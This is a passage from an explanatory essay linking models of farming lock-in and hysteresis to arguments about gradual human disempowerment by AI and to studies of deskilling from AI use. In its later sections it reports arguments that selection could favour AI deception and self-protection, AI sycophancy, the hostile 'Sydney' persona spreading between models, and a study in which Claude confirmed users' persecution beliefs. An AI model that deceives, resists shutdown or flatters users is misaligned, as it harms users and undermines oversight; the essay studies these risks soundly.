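*Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) lists random shocks and changes that happen too fast, along with slowly changing conditions, as ways to leave a stable state. In the example, a shock could restore the weak state in normal weather if it reduced the share of strongly mutualistic types in both populations below 3/7, or about 43%. An epidemic that killed three quarters of the people at random would not do this, because the mix of types would stay the same and the survivors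 would still get most of their food from the crop. This is at least consistent with what happened at Çatalhöyük, where people kept farming as their numbers fell.

### Ten thousand sets of conditions

The full model has 17 parameters. The modellers varied 15 of them together, all but the starting population sizes, and chose 10,000 combinations spread across the possible range. They ran each combination until the model stopped changing, or for at most 5,000 steps.

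Complete coevolution, in which both people and plants shifted to strongly mutualistic types, needed many conditions to hold at once, and *Human-Plant Coevolution* calls it unlikely. This does not mean that farming was improbable in history, because the simulated combinations of conditions were spread evenly over the mathematical possibilities, while real landscapes may have been concentrated among those that produce coevolution. The result is better evidence that mutual benefit alone does not have to lead to mutual dependence, since in many runs people and plants helped each other a little and stayed that way.

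Plants changed more readily than people did. In some runs, plants became domesticated while the people gathering them hardly changed their habits. This resembles what happened in eastern North America, where people domesticated crops long before they relied on them. In other runs, people changed their habits while the plants stayed mostly wild, as in the early cultivation of barley and emmer.

Every parameter except the growth rates and the starting populations had a tipping point, a value at which a slight change led to a very different outcome. In one set of conditions, coevolution depended on whether the least mutualistic plants gave people more than a threshold amount, somewhere between 0 and 0.15 per plant. But each tipping point depended on the other parameters, so scarce wild food or greater variety among the plants could explain the same outcome equally well. Close to a tipping point,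 the change could take up to three times as long.

The most important parameters were the amounts that the most mutualistic types gave their partners. Plentiful alternatives hindered coevolution, especially when people had them. This fits the view that Californians passed up maize because they had enough wild food.

Coevolution could happen even when it made each plant less useful. In one example, the least mutualistic plants gave people 3 units each and the most mutualistic gave only 1.5, but both populations still became strongly mutualistic. The human population can grow in such a case because the total matters more than the amount per plant. With invented numbers, 100 plants that give 3 units each provide 300, while 300 plants that give 1.5 each provide 450.

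This is a reduction in what one organism contributes, not in human health. The model does not measure illness or hours of work, so it cannot reproduce what the skeletons of early farmers show. It does show that a population can grow without an improvement in what each individual contributes.

Populations could also shrink temporarily during the change. In one run, wild conditions could support 100 plants of the least mutualistic type but only 20 of the most mutualistic. The plants became more mutualistic before there were enough people to make up for this lower limit, so their numbers dipped before rising. The modellers suggest that similar dips might explain some of the population declines among Europe's first farmers.

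In a small fraction of runs, one or both populations kept moving back and forth between strong and weak mutualism, so a strong partnership could weaken without any outside change. These runs show that coevolution doesn't have to end in lock-in.

Conditions were fixed in all these runs. The runs are good evidence of tipping points, but they don't establish hysteresis, because the change could reverse at the same threshold where it began. Testing for hysteresis directly requires changing a condition and then changing it back.

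### Agents that learn to farm

Hamon and colleagues ran such a test. Their world is a 30-by-30 grid with a patch of water in the middle. A useless weed outcompetes the most nourishing plant unless an agent intervenes. A third plant, the wild food, appears at random and needs no care but is less nourishing. The agents can walk, carry water and seeds, protect plants and harvest them.

Each agent is a neural network that learns by reinforcement, so actions that lead to rewards become more likely. The agents earn rewards by eating and receive a small penalty for some actions. Nobody programmed them to farm, and each one learns only from its own experience. After 1,024 steps, or about 25 summers and winters, the world starts again with plants and agents in new random positions. The agents keep what they have learned, and the process repeats a million times.

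A group of four agents began as foragers. When wild food was scarce, they gradually learned to clear weeds from around the nourishing plant in summer and to spread water and seeds in winter. They also moved around less, as people did when they settled down.

Farming appeared only if the agents gave enough weight to future rewards. In the successful runs, a reward lost 0.1% of its value for every step of delay, so food a year (40 steps) away was worth 96% as much as food now. At 5% per step, it would be worth only 13% as much. Agents that discounted the future too heavily kept foraging even when wild food was very scarce. Looking further ahead therefore led these agents to farm, so short-sightedness does not explain why they started.

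To test for hysteresis, Hamon and colleagues slowly reduced the supply of wild food during training and then raised it again. The agents foraged at first and switched to farming when wild food became scarce. They kept farming even after wild food rose past the level at which they had switched.

The reason they stayed is less clear. Hamon and colleagues attribute the lock-in to feedbacks between population size, changes to the environment and the abundance of food. But the number of agents in this run was fixed, and each restart wiped out any changes to the land. Only the agents' learned strategies carried over, so these must be the main reason they stayed.

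The agents may also have had no good reason to go back. Where wild food was plentiful, agents rarely discovered farming, although it could have earned them more. Scarcity pushed them to find this better option, and they kept it when the scarcity ended. This is hysteresis, but it is weaker evidence of lock-in, because returning to foraging may not have become any harder.

### A smaller model with two thresholds

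Hamon and colleagues also wrote a simpler model without learning, to study the hysteresis mathematically. It tracks the share of people who farm and the shares of the ground covered by crops, weeds and wild food plants. Farming spreads when it leaves people better off than foraging and declines when it leaves them worse off. Foragers spend effort searching for food, and more of it as wild plants become scarce, while farmers spend effort tending and weeding. The condition that changes is *μ*, the rate at which wild food plants grow back.

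With the published values, a farmer's advantage over a forager is

search cost − 0.7 − 0.54 × weeds − 0.6 × crops

where weeds and crops are shares of the ground. The 0.7 is the cost of tending and the 0.54 comes from the cost of weeding. The last term is negative because foragers in this model get more out of the crops than farmers do, so it works against farming.

Hamon and colleagues say only that the search cost falls as wild plants become more common. For illustration, let it equal the share of the ground without wild food plants divided by the share with them. Once the wild plants reach a steady level, the search cost is 1/*μ* if everyone forages and 1.4/*μ* if everyone farms. It is higher among farmers because the model assumes they come across wild plants 40% more often than foragers do, and so use up more of them.

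If everyone forages, the crop disappears and weeds cover 1/(1 + *μ*) of the ground. If everyone farms, the weeds disappear and the crop covers 1.4/(1.4 + *μ*). These values give the following advantages.

| Regrowth of wild food (*μ*) | Farmer's advantage if everyone forages | Farmer's advantage if everyone farms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.25 | +0.67 |
| 1.0 | +0.03 | +0.35 |
| 1.2 | −0.11 | +0.14 |
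| 1.4 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

In a population of foragers at *μ* = 1.2, anyone who tries farming does worse than the others, so foraging continues. When *μ* falls below about 1.04, the first farmers do better and everyone eventually copies them. If *μ* then returns to 1.2, a farmer who goes back to foraging does worse, because the other farmers have thinned out the wild plants. Foraging returns only when *μ* rises above 1.4. Between 1.04 and 1.4, people do better by following the same way of life as those around them.

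In the published run, *μ* falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and rises back to 1.2, and the farmers keep farming. With the search cost assumed here, 1.2 is below the upper threshold. The paper's abstract calls farming "effectively irreversible" once established, but under its equations people can leave when wild food becomes plentiful enough.

The gap between the thresholds also depends on how much wild food farmers use up. If they used it at the same rate as foragers, the upper threshold in this illustration would drop from 1.4 to 1.0. That is below the lower threshold of 1.04, so the hysteresis would disappear. Real farmers might well reduce the supply of wild food by clearing woods for fields, but the size of the reduction would vary from place to place. In a region where farming left the wild food largely intact, this mechanism would do little to keep people farming.

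The equations do not fully explain why the learning agents kept farming. In the equations, farmers keep farming because they have depleted the wild plants. The learning agents start in a fresh world each time and keep farming because of what they have learned. Crops in the equations also spread suddenly and then decline as wild food recovers, whereas the learning agents keep increasing their crops.

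### Free riders and inherited strategies

Farming failed to develop in groups of more than about five learning agents. Any agent could eat the crop, including those that had not weeded or watered it. In larger groups, these free riders took more of the harvest, so agents had less reason to tend the plants. The group size limit rose to about ten when agents kept their positions from one restart to the next. A real village would face the same problem, which property rules could reduce.

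Hamon and colleagues found another way around this problem by letting successful agents reproduce and removing unsuccessful ones. Each new agent began with a copy of its parent's strategy, and free riders could reproduce on the same terms. The population stayed at about 15 unless farming took hold, in which case it grew, up to a limit of 32 that the researchers had set to save computing power.

The likely reason is that newcomers no longer started from nothing. An agent learning in a crowded world may find other agents' crops before it learns to grow its own, while the child of a farmer already knows how. Groups with many farmers also produced more food and so had more descendants. Hamon and colleagues call this transfer from parent to child social learning, but copying a whole strategy at birth is closer to inheritance. Real children learn from several people and can combine or reject what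 they are taught.

### What the simulations leave out

The learning agents cannot store food. Hamon and colleagues expect that storage would make farming more stable, since people could eat stored food through the winter. It could also make farming harder to leave by giving people something to guard, or easier by giving them food to live on while they relearned how to forage. The simulation cannot show which effect would be stronger.

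The plants in that simulation do not evolve either. The agents can become better farmers, but the crop never loses its ability to seed itself, so it does not come to depend on them as domesticated wheat depends on people. *Human-Plant Coevolution* lets the plants change, but its people cannot plan, and a type with better foraging skills gains nothing if the crop already provides most of the food.

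The run in which agents kept farming also leaves out population growth, and therefore the population ratchet. Lenton and Scheffer (2024) argue in *Spread of the cycles* that this ratchet locked people into farming, which had been a reversible sideline to foraging. The ratchet could trap a village even if everyone still knew how to forage and would prefer to.

Other models leave more room for a return to foraging. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* uses equations that can produce long coexistence between foragers and farmers, or a reversion from one way of life to the other. Its tests focus on cases where the foragers disappeared, because archaeologists find those most often. A model tested only on such cases could fit the evidence well and still be little help in predicting when people would return to foraging, as some in Neolithic Britain may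 have done.

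## Two accounts of how reliance on AI could cost people control

In the farming simulations, people and crops often come to need each other more. Two recent theoretical papers examine whether growing reliance on AI could cost people control without a takeover. They differ on whether people would remain necessary. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states could stop needing people, and that people would then lose much of their influence over these systems. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether people and AI could become so interdependent that they evolve as a single unit. People would still be essential to that unit, but they might not be in charge of it.

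### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AI systems, meaning how far a system satisfies what people want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these institutions also run on people's work and thought, so whoever leads them has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and cooperative.
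3. As AI takes over work and thinking, institutions need people less, and people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one area causes losses in others. A company that grows rich from AI, for example, can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. Together, these losses could leave people unable to command resources or affect what happens, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

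None of this requires an AI system that disobeys or plots. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked.

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people get their money from work. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave little other work to move on to. In a simplified model they adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence against their argument.

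Employers have reasons to prefer AI, since they can copy it, run it all night and avoid the taxes and rules that come with human staff. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them may train for it, and employers who cannot find trained people then have another reason to use AI. The human workers needed as a fallback could disappear before the AI system is good enough to replace them.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need has pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. They compare a future government funded by taxes on AI companies to today's rentier states, which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. An automated police force would also remove a check on rulers, because human officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

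The rentier states are some of the paper's best evidence because they show what can happen when a government needs its people less, whatever the reason. But the effect is not automatic. Norway stayed a democracy after it grew rich from oil, though it also kept taxing its citizens heavily.

The argument about culture is harder to test. Ideas used to spread only through people, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so the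 example does not show that an idea can spread without human interest.

The fifth step explains why one institution might fail to correct another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This policy keeps people comfortable but weakens them politically, because the government no longer needs their taxes and they cannot live without its payments. How much it weakens them would depend on the policy's design, since a government can cut a monthly payment more easily than it can seize shares that people own outright.

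*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds a step in which people come to need AI more. A company first uses AI to write emails, then to manage projects, and eventually to run whole departments and supply chains. Business speeds up until companies can keep up only by using more AI, so each use creates a reason for the next. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off would destroy their livelihoods. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. In this account, people lose control without ever choosing to give it up, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money.

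This resembles Hodder's account of Çatalhöyük, where each repair to a mud-brick house led to more repairs. But the residents ended up with more work and kept the skills to do it. With AI, people may have less work and forget how to do it, which could make it harder to stop relying on AI.

### Wheat kept needing farmers

The crop comparison fails on the point central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which is that AI systems might stop needing people. Even as farmers came to depend on wheat, it still depended on them, so a way of growing wheat that killed off the growers would have ended too. This protected farmers only a little, since they could be short, sick and overworked and still raise enough children to keep sowing. But if AI systems could one day build and run their own power stations and data centres, people would not have even that protection.

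Farm horses may be a closer comparison than wheat. They depended on people and did essential work, but their numbers fell sharply once farmers had tractors. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in their worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. That comparison is too mild in one respect, because a farm needs its cattle and the systems in this scenario would not need people.

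The history of grain also suggests that usefulness gives people less power than the argument assumes. The rulers of ancient Egypt depended on farmers but still taxed them heavily, and the farmers seem to have gained some influence when they had somewhere else to go. Being needed helps people who can withhold what they provide. Several of Kulveit and colleagues' examples, such as strikes and soldiers who refuse orders, fit this narrower claim. So people could lose influence while institutions still need them, if the consequences of refusing become too severe. They could also keep some influence after their work loses its value, if they still control something else that matters, such as land or electricity.

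Kulveit and colleagues call the possible loss of influence "effectively irreversible". Their argument gives good reasons to expect lock-in, since people would have lost skills, income and political influence by the time they wanted to go back. It does not establish hysteresis, which would require two different thresholds. They list where such tipping points lie as a question for future research.

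### Resistance and competition

People might notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it down. Jedlička examines two papers closely, including Kulveit and colleagues', and argues that in both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded protection from AI.

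Jedlička names several other social processes that the scenarios leave out. People act on their beliefs about a technology, which can change the outcome, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union, with its stronger regulation and social security, may cope with job losses better than the United States, while the Communist Party can control how AI spreads in China. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often fight to get it back, which psychologists call reactance.

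Jedlička develops the idea of a "social singularity" from these processes. This would be the point at which people's expectations of AI that surpasses human ability became strong enough to change how companies develop it or governments regulate it. It would come before the more familiar technological singularity, when AI actually surpasses human ability and transforms society. If people predicted that AI would disempower them, their response could then prevent the prediction from coming true.

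The criticism is fair about conflict, which Kulveit and colleagues treat briefly. It is less fair about feedback, because they do discuss measures that could slow the loss of control, including mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and social norms against handing over too much to AI. They expect these measures to weaken, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and because countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. They don't estimate how quickly this would happen.

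Jedlička's critique is a good reason to expect more varied outcomes than a smooth decline, but only a weak reason to expect that people will keep control. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Some of the processes Jedlička identifies as missing would also speed up the loss of control. People who grow attached to AI companions may defend them, and workers whose jobs depend on AI companies may form what Jedlička calls an "AI-loyalist" bloc. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

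Much depends on whether competitors really have no choice. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, a report on a meeting about life after AI matches people at most tasks, describes a disagreement about this. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued from history that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, used game theory to argue that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare and neither would gain by changing course alone.

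Patell's result shows that competition between states doesn't have to erode welfare. But even if an equilibrium that preserves welfare exists, states may not reach it, and the result does not cover a world with many states or thousands of competing companies. The workshop's organiser concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to survive. Kulveit and colleagues likewise write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

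### Losing power and living better

A group can lose power relative to others and still live better than before. Britain's aristocrats lost much of their influence during the Industrial Revolution, but they did not necessarily become poorer, and most other people eventually gained. Retired people live on savings and pensions without doing any work that others need, and the law protects them from neighbours who could overpower them. If people owned property and the courts still enforced their rights, they might prosper in an economy run mostly by AI.

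Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this reply by distinguishing relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. They give the example of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than before, with new tools and wider audiences, but have little influence in the states that now surround them. They regard such a future as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people could no longer direct most resources towards their own goals. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and safety could reasonably disagree.

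The two forms can also occur together. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year, all of which go to people. Later it produces 1,000, and people receive 200. Their income has doubled, but their share of the total has fallen to a fifth. Suppose also that AI companies bid for land and energy, and the price of both rises tenfold, in line with the size of the economy. People can then buy twice as much of anything whose price has not changed, but only a fifth as much land and energy as before. They might have unlimited entertainment but struggle to afford a home. The outcome depends on how much land and energy people own, since owners would gain from the higher prices.

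The aristocracy is an imperfect precedent because those who overtook it were also people, who wanted food, housing and laws that protected property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who draws the opposite lesson from the same history. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth, and entrepreneurs still took over their position, so owning capital may not be enough to keep power when an economy changes quickly. The comparison with pensioners has a similar weakness, because pensioners can rely on the law only while courts and governments serve people, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would continue. The reply shows that relative decline need not lead to poverty, but it depends on institutions that would also be under pressure.

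### One individual made of two

Rainey and Hochberg start from the origin of complex cells. Two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, began living together, probably in a loose and perhaps hostile relationship, and over time they merged. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Biologists call the resulting cell a new evolutionary individual because natural selection acts on it as a whole. Ant colonies and the first many-celled organisms arose through similar transitions.

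In a scenario that a science forum quotes from the article, a decentralised AI system would coordinate people's memory, behaviour and decisions, much as the nucleus regulates a cell, while people would provide energy, bodies and reproduction. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists some early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see: AI systems already influence whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can access, and people who rely on AI to remember and decide may find it harder to manage without it.

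According to *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), dependence alone would not create an evolutionary individual. Combinations of people and AI would also have to differ from one another, those differences would have to affect how many new combinations each one produced, and the new combinations would have to resemble the ones that produced them.

Suppose one family in ten has an AI system that gives unusually good medical advice, and these families raise three children each while the others raise two. If every child inherits a copy of the family's system, and the two kinds of family do not intermarry, the better system will be in about 46% of families after five generations. Selection then acts on the family and its AI together. If the children instead buy whatever system is best when they grow up, families no longer pass on their AI. The good system may spread even faster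 through sales, but the families who had it first gain no lasting advantage.

Current AI is much closer to the second case. Millions of people share a few models, which companies retrain and replace. Rainey classifies these as persistent systems that can change which people succeed but have no offspring. A true transition would need AI systems that reproduce and form lasting partnerships with people, or systems that children reliably inherit from their parents. Rainey sees faint beginnings of inheritance in the devices, subscriptions and settings that parents pass on. But five human generations take about 125 years, and no current AI product has lasted more than a small part of that time.

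*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* sets a further condition. It explains that in the standard biological cases, the parts lose the ability to reproduce independently, and mechanisms develop that align their interests. A mitochondrion cannot reproduce outside its cell, but people can still have children without help from AI.

Farming suggests that these conditions are hard to meet. Rainey and Hochberg compare AI to agriculture, which people created and which then changed human evolution. Farm children could inherit seed from their parents, and a family with better seed could perhaps raise more children. Yet after thousands of years of mutual dependence, a farming family and its wheat are still separate, probably because families could exchange seed with neighbours, switch to barley or leave for the city. As long as partners can separate and find new ones, selection acts mostly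 on each partner alone.

Companies could meet the conditions sooner than families. They vary and compete, but they do not normally produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company's routines, knowledge and decision-making were all contained in a portable AI system. The owners could copy the system to a new place and hire new people to work with it, and the most easily copied companies would multiply. These companies would tend to hire and keep people who followed the system's routines. The scenario is speculative, but it does not require any change in how people have children, and each generation of companies could last months instead of decades.

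### Whether lost autonomy is a harm

Rainey and Hochberg accept that people might become subordinate to systems they had designed. They write that, from an evolutionary point of view, this may be neither abnormal nor "necessarily undesirable". Genes, cells and microbes all lost autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced more stable and complex forms of life. A person may also gain from giving up some independence, as patients do when they rely on a surgeon.

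The argument shows only that losing autonomy isn't always bad. A whole can be stable and complex even if its parts fare badly. This matters more for people than for bacteria, which as far as anyone knows cannot suffer or regret losing their freedom. Early farming populations grew while many of their members became shorter and had worse teeth, so a larger unit can succeed in ways that harm the people in it.

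Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the transition towards cooperation while keeping human agency, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), which also reports that they find it hard to predict whether such a change would be beneficial. Rainey's later paper is more pessimistic. It points out that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees the leading role to the lineage that began a transition. So although people made AI, they could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

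Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a combination of people and AI could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without being a cognitive individual. People inside it could lose control even if no person or machine was directing the whole.

People are safer from extinction in this account than in Kulveit and colleagues' worst case, since a unit that needs people to reproduce cannot continue if they all die. But mitochondria have remained in cells for a very long time without regaining any independence. Mutual dependence could likewise keep humanity alive while leaving people little say in how they live.

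### Does AI evolve or do people breed it?

Rainey and Hochberg also warn that AI could become uncontrollable if it began to evolve by natural selection. Dan Hendrycks had argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that such evolution is already under way. Companies build many AI systems, then keep and copy the ones that compete best. If deception or self-protection helps a system compete, those traits should spread. A careful developer may remove them, but others can still sell systems that have them.

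The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that this is more like domestication. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct it towards their own goals. AI developers can select for obedience, just as dog breeders can select for gentleness. Even fierce competition between companies need not favour selfish AI if customers want obedient systems. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Boudry describes the paper as a somewhat competitive collaboration, because Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is.

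In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whether biological or software. He is more doubtful about the better-known argument that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect itself because it cannot achieve its goals if someone turns it off. An article published by Human Progress takes the same view of domestication but adds that people should avoid creating AI that evolves in uncontrolled, competitive environments.

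Hendrycks had partly answered the objection in advance. He argued that developers select traits that make sense under the pressures they face, rather than whatever traits they would ideally like. If someone breeds an AI system to be more competitive, calling the process artificial selection changes little. Anyone who dismisses natural selection as negligible would have to show either that it will not happen or that it will be weak, and it would be weak only if adaptation were slow, there were few different AI systems and they faced little competition.

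The disagreement is partly about how large an advantage selfish traits give AI systems in the market. The formula for wheat can illustrate why the size matters. Suppose systems with a selfish trait start with 1% of the market. If the ratio of their sales to everyone else's grows by 50% a year, they reach half the market in about 11 years. If it grows by 5% a year, they need about 94 years, which gives regulators and customers far more time to react. If the trait puts customers off, it disappears. Hendrycks assumes that selfishness often gives an advantage, while Boudry and Friederich doubt it, and neither side has measured the advantage.

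*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich. It argues that developers select AI for usefulness, so AI should become submissive and even sycophantic instead of trying to dominate its users. But sycophancy is not reassuring, because, as Jedlička notes, a system that companies optimise to please its users may endorse their harmful beliefs and intentions. Few developers intended to make AI flatter people. They rewarded answers that people liked, which included flattery, in a process similar to the unconscious selection that changed wheat.

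The history of crops therefore makes the word "domestication" less reassuring. Boudry and Friederich have in mind breeders who know what they want, but the first people to domesticate cereals probably did not foresee the result. AI developers know far more than Neolithic farmers did and have far better tests, so they are more likely to notice an unwanted trait, but they still have to be willing to remove it when customers like it.

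Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not assume that AI wants power, so it would still apply if developers fully succeeded in making AI obedient. A company can replace its staff with perfectly obedient systems, and a government can replace its soldiers. An AI system that obeys its owner may do little for the people whose work it has taken over.

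## Doctors, programmers and AI laboratories that rely on AI

Even if an AI system obeys every instruction, effective control requires people who understand the work well enough to notice when the system gets it wrong. A workplace also needs people who can do the work themselves if the system fails or has to be turned off. Using AI every day could leave the workplace with too few people who can do either.

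A skill can disappear because people lose it, because newcomers never learn it, or because nobody needs it any more. Few programmers today can write machine code, the instructions a processor carries out, because programs called compilers produce it reliably. Hardly anyone regards this as a loss of control. When a skill disappears, effective control weakens only if people need that skill to check a system or to manage without the system.

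### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers. Software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In 20 randomised trials, it raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma by about 8 percentage points on average.

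In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly use AI software work without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on randomly chosen days. This let the researchers compare unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

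| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

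These figures illustrate how lock-in could arise. A clinic that gave up the software after three months would expect its detection rate to drop from 25.3% to 22.4%, which is a good reason to keep it. Yet the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had the software, so the clinic would be keeping it to make up for a decline that began when the software arrived. This is only an illustration, because the differences between the rate with the software on and each of the other two rates are small enough to be due to chance.

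The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed, especially since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. Doctors with fuller lists may also have searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this.

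Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, dropping at one of them from 39.7% to about 28%. Unusually good months are often followed by ordinary ones even when nobody's skill has changed, which could explain why some centres fell further than others. It explains less well why detection fell at all four.

The harm to patients may also have been smaller than the headline figure suggests. Advanced adenomas are the growths most likely to become cancer, and doctors found about 0.06 of them per examination both before and after. The doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to determine this.

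Even if the software caused the whole decline, doctors with decades of experience probably did not forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and felt less responsible when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such software, and another in which people reading breast scans detected less when they expected computer help. People can regain attention much faster than a forgotten skill. To find out which the doctors had lost, researchers would have to take the software away for months and see whether detection recovered. This test would also provide the first evidence for or against hysteresis.

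Not all the evidence from colonoscopy points to a decline in doctors' skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on research by Okumura and colleagues, describes their results as "a reassuring signal". Software that marks adenomas could plausibly train doctors to recognise them. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without AI.

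### Programmers learning a new library

The Polish doctors had mastered their work before AI arrived, but people who use AI from the start may never master theirs. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once.

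All participants completed the same short coding tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the correct code, and the other half worked with the instructions and a web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to check what an AI system has written.

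The assistant did not save much time either, partly because some users spent many minutes writing questions. Programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, which is probably one reason they learned more.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code, or who kept pasting in errors for it to fix, scored below 40% on average. Others asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, or had it write code and then asked why the code worked. They averaged 65% or more, about the same as the group without AI. But only two to seven people used the assistant in each of these ways, and they chose how to use it themselves. The programmers who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin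 with and might have done well anyway.

An experiment in a Turkish high school avoids that problem because students did not choose how their AI worked. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), nearly a thousand students did mathematics practice with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that offered hints written with teachers' help, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users later did 17% worse on an exam without AI than students who had practiced without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI. The design of the tool can therefore prevent most of the harm, at least for school mathematics.

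Another recent paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports a similar result. All these experiments are short, though, and a programmer who understands little of a library after an hour may understand it well after a year of using it with AI. Shen and Tamkin's assistant also only answered questions, whereas many programmers now use agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code on their own. With agents, a person can complete a project while reading even less of the code, so the effect on learning could be larger.

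### Personal decisions in real conversations

A person can also hand over a judgement that requires no professional training, such as whether a partner has behaved badly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, looked for this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's own AI model, Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions they would not otherwise have chosen. An AI model rated how serious each risk was, so that staff did not have to read private conversations, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with human ones. The risk of false beliefs was severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, the risk to value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and the risk to actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder forms appeared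 in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70.

In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In other cases, it wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send word for word. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Even a rate of 1 in 1,300 would amount to about 77,000 of every 100 million conversations.

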